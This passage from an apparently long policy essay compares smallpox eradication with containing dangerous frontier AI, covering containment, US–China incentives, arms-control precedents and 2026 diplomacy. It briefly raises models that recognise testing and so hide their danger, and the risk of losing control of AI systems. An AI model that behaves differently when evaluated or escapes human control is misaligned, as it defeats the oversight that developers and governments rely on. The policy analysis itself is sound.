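With 20 workers, the chance that at least one reports the project is only 18%. This calculation assumes that workers decide independently, but they do not, especially if they all fear the same security service. Biopreparat had about 40 facilities, yet Western governments apparently learned of the Soviet smallpox work only in 1989, when a scientist defected. Rewards for reporting are therefore more promising against companies in open countries than against secret state programmes, and they work best while a project still needs a large staff.

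Evaluators working inside a company can see things that satellites cannot. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is fair, since publishing new methods makes the work easier to repeat. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as governments had to trust the smallpox commissioners who heard Iran's account in confidence. Such evaluators also work with a company's consent, which a developer with something to hide would be less likely to give, as WHO found in Somalia in 1976.

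### Would stopping the leaders be containment?

Smallpox teams could concentrate on a patient's family and neighbours, who were most of the people at risk. Restricting a few leading AI developers is appealing for a similar reason. They own or rent the largest computing sites, outsiders can identify them, and a dangerous new capability will probably appear there first.

The comparison with smallpox works best before a model leaves its developer. Isolation could stop smallpox only if patients infected fewer than one other person, on average, before their illness became visible. For an AI model, the corresponding moment is when its developer recognises the danger. If the developer has not released the weights and nobody has stolen them by then, it can isolate the model completely. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may make the danger harder to recognise.

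Once a model's weights are public, containment has almost no chance of working. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a fast office connection can copy in a little over two hours. Smallpox took about two weeks to pass from one patient to the next, which gave a late team time to catch up. Teams in West Africa also had help from widespread immunity, whereas people have no general protection against a dangerous model. Regulators could still control the large groups of chips needed to run many copies at once, but they could not control somebody running a few.

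Other developers can also reach the same capability without copying. If only the leaders stopped, the developers behind them might catch up within months, judging by the lag in hacking skills that AISI measured. They might take longer if they had been relying on distillation, because they would have no stronger models to learn from. To contain a capability for longer, regulators would have to restrict those followers too, and then the developers behind them. Better chips and training methods would bring the capability within reach of more developers each year, many of them at sites too small to find by satellite.

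## Whether rival powers share an interest in stopping dangerous AI

Most of the leading AI developers and those close behind them are based in the United States or China, so restricting them would take an agreement between the two countries. The smallpox campaign showed that rival superpowers can cooperate against something neither wants, but the United States and China both want AI.

### Who has used smallpox as a precedent

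Writers who present smallpox eradication as a model for rival powers have mostly been concerned with problems other than AI. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a US$100,000 award jointly to William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov, who had died in 1987. The institute's announcement, *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), is about Covid-19, trust in science and collaboration during the Cold War, and does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a remark by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that biology had eradicated smallpox and banned bioweapons and was therefore a role model for other sciences. The Soviet Union had secretly broken that ban, which Tegmark did not mention.

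Brookings used the same precedent to argue for American and Chinese cooperation on Covid vaccines. CSIS names two threats in its case study, pandemics and climate change. It credits the success against smallpox to WHO's help, each superpower's self-interest, and health experts' freedom to work without much political interference.

Direct applications of the smallpox case to AI are harder to find. Summify's *Smallpox Vaccines*, a machine-made index entry, lists a video in which a speaker cites US–Soviet work on the vaccine as evidence that rivals could collaborate on AI safety, but the entry does not identify the speaker. Other people worried about AI draw a lesson for individuals from the campaign, because a few people with little authority kept pushing for eradication when senior officials thought it unrealistic. That may be encouraging, but it doesn't show whether governments would agree.

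### Incentives compared

| | Smallpox in the 1960s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gains from it** | Almost nobody | Developers, investors, customers and armed forces |
| **Where the danger comes from** | Poorer countries; both superpowers had eliminated the disease | Largely the two powers' own companies |
| **What success would bring** | An end to precautions that cost the United States about US$150 million a year | Less risk, but also less income and military power |
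| **Agreement about the danger** | Nobody doubted that smallpox killed people | Experts and governments disagree |
| **Cost of acting alone** | Modest, and the aid still reduced imported cases | A rival might get ahead |

The difference in the last row matters most. If the Soviet Union had abandoned the campaign in 1970, American aid to West Africa would still have done some good. If the United States stopped its frontier AI projects and China did not, the United States would lose its lead and still face whatever danger the Chinese projects created.

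A simple model shows how much fear of disaster it would take to outweigh this. Suppose a power that continues alone gains an advantage *A*, and the power that stopped loses the same amount. Let *p* be the chance that continuing ends in disaster, for example because people lose control of an AI system, and let *L* be each power's loss if it does. For simplicity, assume *p* is the same whether one or both powers continue.

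A government that expects its rival to stop can either stop too, and get 0, or continue, and get *A* − *pL* on average. It does better to stop only if

*p* > *A*/*L*.

Below this threshold, each government does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each government prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will, which is called an assurance game. Nobody gained anything from the spread of smallpox, so *A* was close to zero and even a small danger was reason enough to end it.

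If the disaster would cost 20 times as much as the advantage is worth, the threshold is 5%. A government that put the chance of disaster at 10% would want a deal, and one that put it at 1% would not. Suspicion raises the threshold. If there is a chance *q* that the rival will secretly continue, stopping is better only if

*p* > *A*/(*L*(1 − *q*)).

With a *q* of 50%, the threshold doubles to 10%. Good verification therefore lets governments reach an agreement when they are less worried about the danger. The model simplifies by treating each government as one person with one opinion of the danger, and nobody can measure *L* or *A*. It still shows why disagreement about the danger is such an obstacle, since one unworried government is enough to prevent a deal.

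### Whether fear could create a common interest

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the fear is justified. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in July, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is probably a few years away and that none of the default ways of reaching it is safe. His team's "Plan A" is a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, share much more information and spread the benefits of AI widely. If he is right about control, the winner of a race might not be able to direct the AI it had built, so *p* would be larger than it looks and *A* would be smaller.

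Other advocates propose a conditional treaty, which would restrict development only once models were close to being able to cause a global disaster. Governments that disagree about the danger today could sign it more easily, because sceptics would expect the condition never to be met. The governments would still have to agree on a test for that condition and on who should carry it out.

Both countries also share a second, narrower interest in keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, who threaten both governments. Misuse by these groups is the part of the AI problem that most resembles smallpox, because neither government gains much when they get better tools. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation* that both countries have reason to agree that their companies should test for risks such as hacking, and later biological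 weapons, and not deploy AI that would allow such uses.

Even an agreement on misuse would cost some companies money. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so preventing misuse might mean publishing less, and Chinese companies compete largely by publishing. An agreement on misuse would also leave both countries free to train stronger models for themselves, so it would do little about the danger Kokotajlo describes.

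### Arms control as the closer precedent

Most writers on American and Chinese cooperation look to the nuclear side of the Cold War instead. The reason is easy to see, because nuclear weapons, like AI and unlike smallpox, were something that both powers valued and each feared in the other's hands. They propose several different precedents:

- **Testing methods of verification together.** *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It helped the two governments make progress on arms control agreements.
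- **Sharing safety devices.** RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points to cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation.
- **Exchanging safety practice without common laws.** Castro (2025) compares joint research, incident reports and adversarial testing of AI models to US–Soviet work on nuclear safety.
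- **A joint research institute.** The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* recommends copying the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which the superpowers helped to set up while the United States was still fighting in Vietnam.

MacCarthy and Schonander also mention satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. They suggest that American and Chinese experts could start by comparing ways to test whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

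These are good precedents for making a dangerous technology safer while both sides keep it. Locks on warheads, for example, do not reduce the number of warheads. The nearest Cold War attempt to stop a whole kind of technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective checks and did not stop the Soviet programme. Arms control is a closer comparison than smallpox eradication because it began from the same conflict of interests, but its record gives no particular reason to expect that a ban on dangerous AI would hold.

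### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then let the talks lapse. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start again. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) supported resuming the talks because discussing safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China's negotiators presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but reveal little.

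The first new session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working groups. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

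In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told the same gathering that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not let regulation stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In the model's terms, he was describing a low *p* and a high *A*.

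The main result of the meeting, which Bessent announced in an interview afterwards, was an agreement between the two presidents that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not limit how capable either side's models may become. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. That week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

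The dispute over distillation makes deeper cooperation harder. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. It is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. The smallpox experts who toured Soviet and American vaccine plants in 1968 could compare production data freely because a better Soviet vaccine did not threaten the United States. AI researchers who compare safety methods, by contrast, may also reveal how to build a stronger model.

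### Proposals without both powers

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The World Health Assembly took seven years to fund smallpox eradication after voting for it, even though no member had opposed the goal.

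The most detailed plan came from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September but opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

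Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones and Anthropic sells the technology it wants regulated. But a waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, because they have much stronger models to delay. Even if a company benefits from a rule, the danger could still be real and the public could still need the rule.

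Foreign competition is a stronger objection to doing this in one country. AISI estimates that the best open models, most of them Chinese, are only four to seven months behind in hacking. One wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that gap, but two would take four to six months and could use up most or all of it, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on distillation that they slow down too. American law could therefore gain some time without China's agreement, but probably only once or twice.

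### What could do WHO's job

WHO could not force any government to vaccinate people or admit inspectors. CSIS notes that its strength depends on the money and cooperation its members provide. An essay on War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, credits eradication to the two superpowers, arguing that WHO's leaders opposed the campaign and that WHO had no material power. Marcolino Candau did have private doubts, but the essay undervalues WHO's smallpox unit. Neither superpower could have credibly tested the other's vaccine or certified that its allies were free of the disease. WHO also let them share credit that neither would have wanted to leave to the other.

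Several existing or proposed bodies could do part of this work for AI.

| Candidate | What it could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Direct contact between the two leading powers | No independent inspectors |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A shared public account of the risks | Advises but does not inspect |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Common tests for models | Began without China |
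| Paris Call | Includes leading companies as well as governments | Neither the United States nor China signed |
| Joint research institute | Regular work between scientists from both sides | No authority over companies |

The UN panel has 40 members, and Bengio is a co-chair, according to an outline of another interview on CEOInterviews. The panel might help most with the disagreement about *p*, since governments are more likely to accept a judgement their own scientists helped write. The safety institutes are better placed to set technical standards, as WHO did for smallpox vaccine.

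None of them could succeed by persuasion alone. Persuasion worked for WHO because it mostly asked governments to do what they already wanted to do, and others paid part of the cost. It never had to ask the United States or the Soviet Union to give up a profitable industry or a source of military power. When governments had something to hide, as Iran, Iraq and Somalia did, they could keep WHO's staff away from the evidence for months or years.

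An AI body would therefore need inspection rights that WHO never had, or the two powers would have to inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. Direct inspection needs no new world organisation, but other countries would have to trust what the two governments report.

### Cooperating and cheating at the same time

The secret Soviet smallpox weapon did not ruin the eradication campaign, because WHO could test Soviet vaccine without trusting the people who sent it. American and Chinese experts could likewise exchange methods for testing AI models without trusting each other, since each side can try a method for itself.

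Promises about a country's own behaviour are harder to verify. Nobody outside can see whether an officer really considered an AI system's advice before approving an attack. The incident channel also depends on each government reporting incidents that embarrass it, which the Soviet government did not do after the Aralsk outbreak.

Cheating would do far more damage to an agreement to stop dangerous AI projects than it did to smallpox eradication, because the hidden project would be what the agreement was meant to prevent. Cheating would also become more tempting over time. Like the smallpox weapon, a secret AI project would gain value as the other side lowered its guard, because the rival would lose its lead as its researchers moved to other work. The project would also become easier to hide, so inspectors would need more access in the tenth year of an agreement than in the first.
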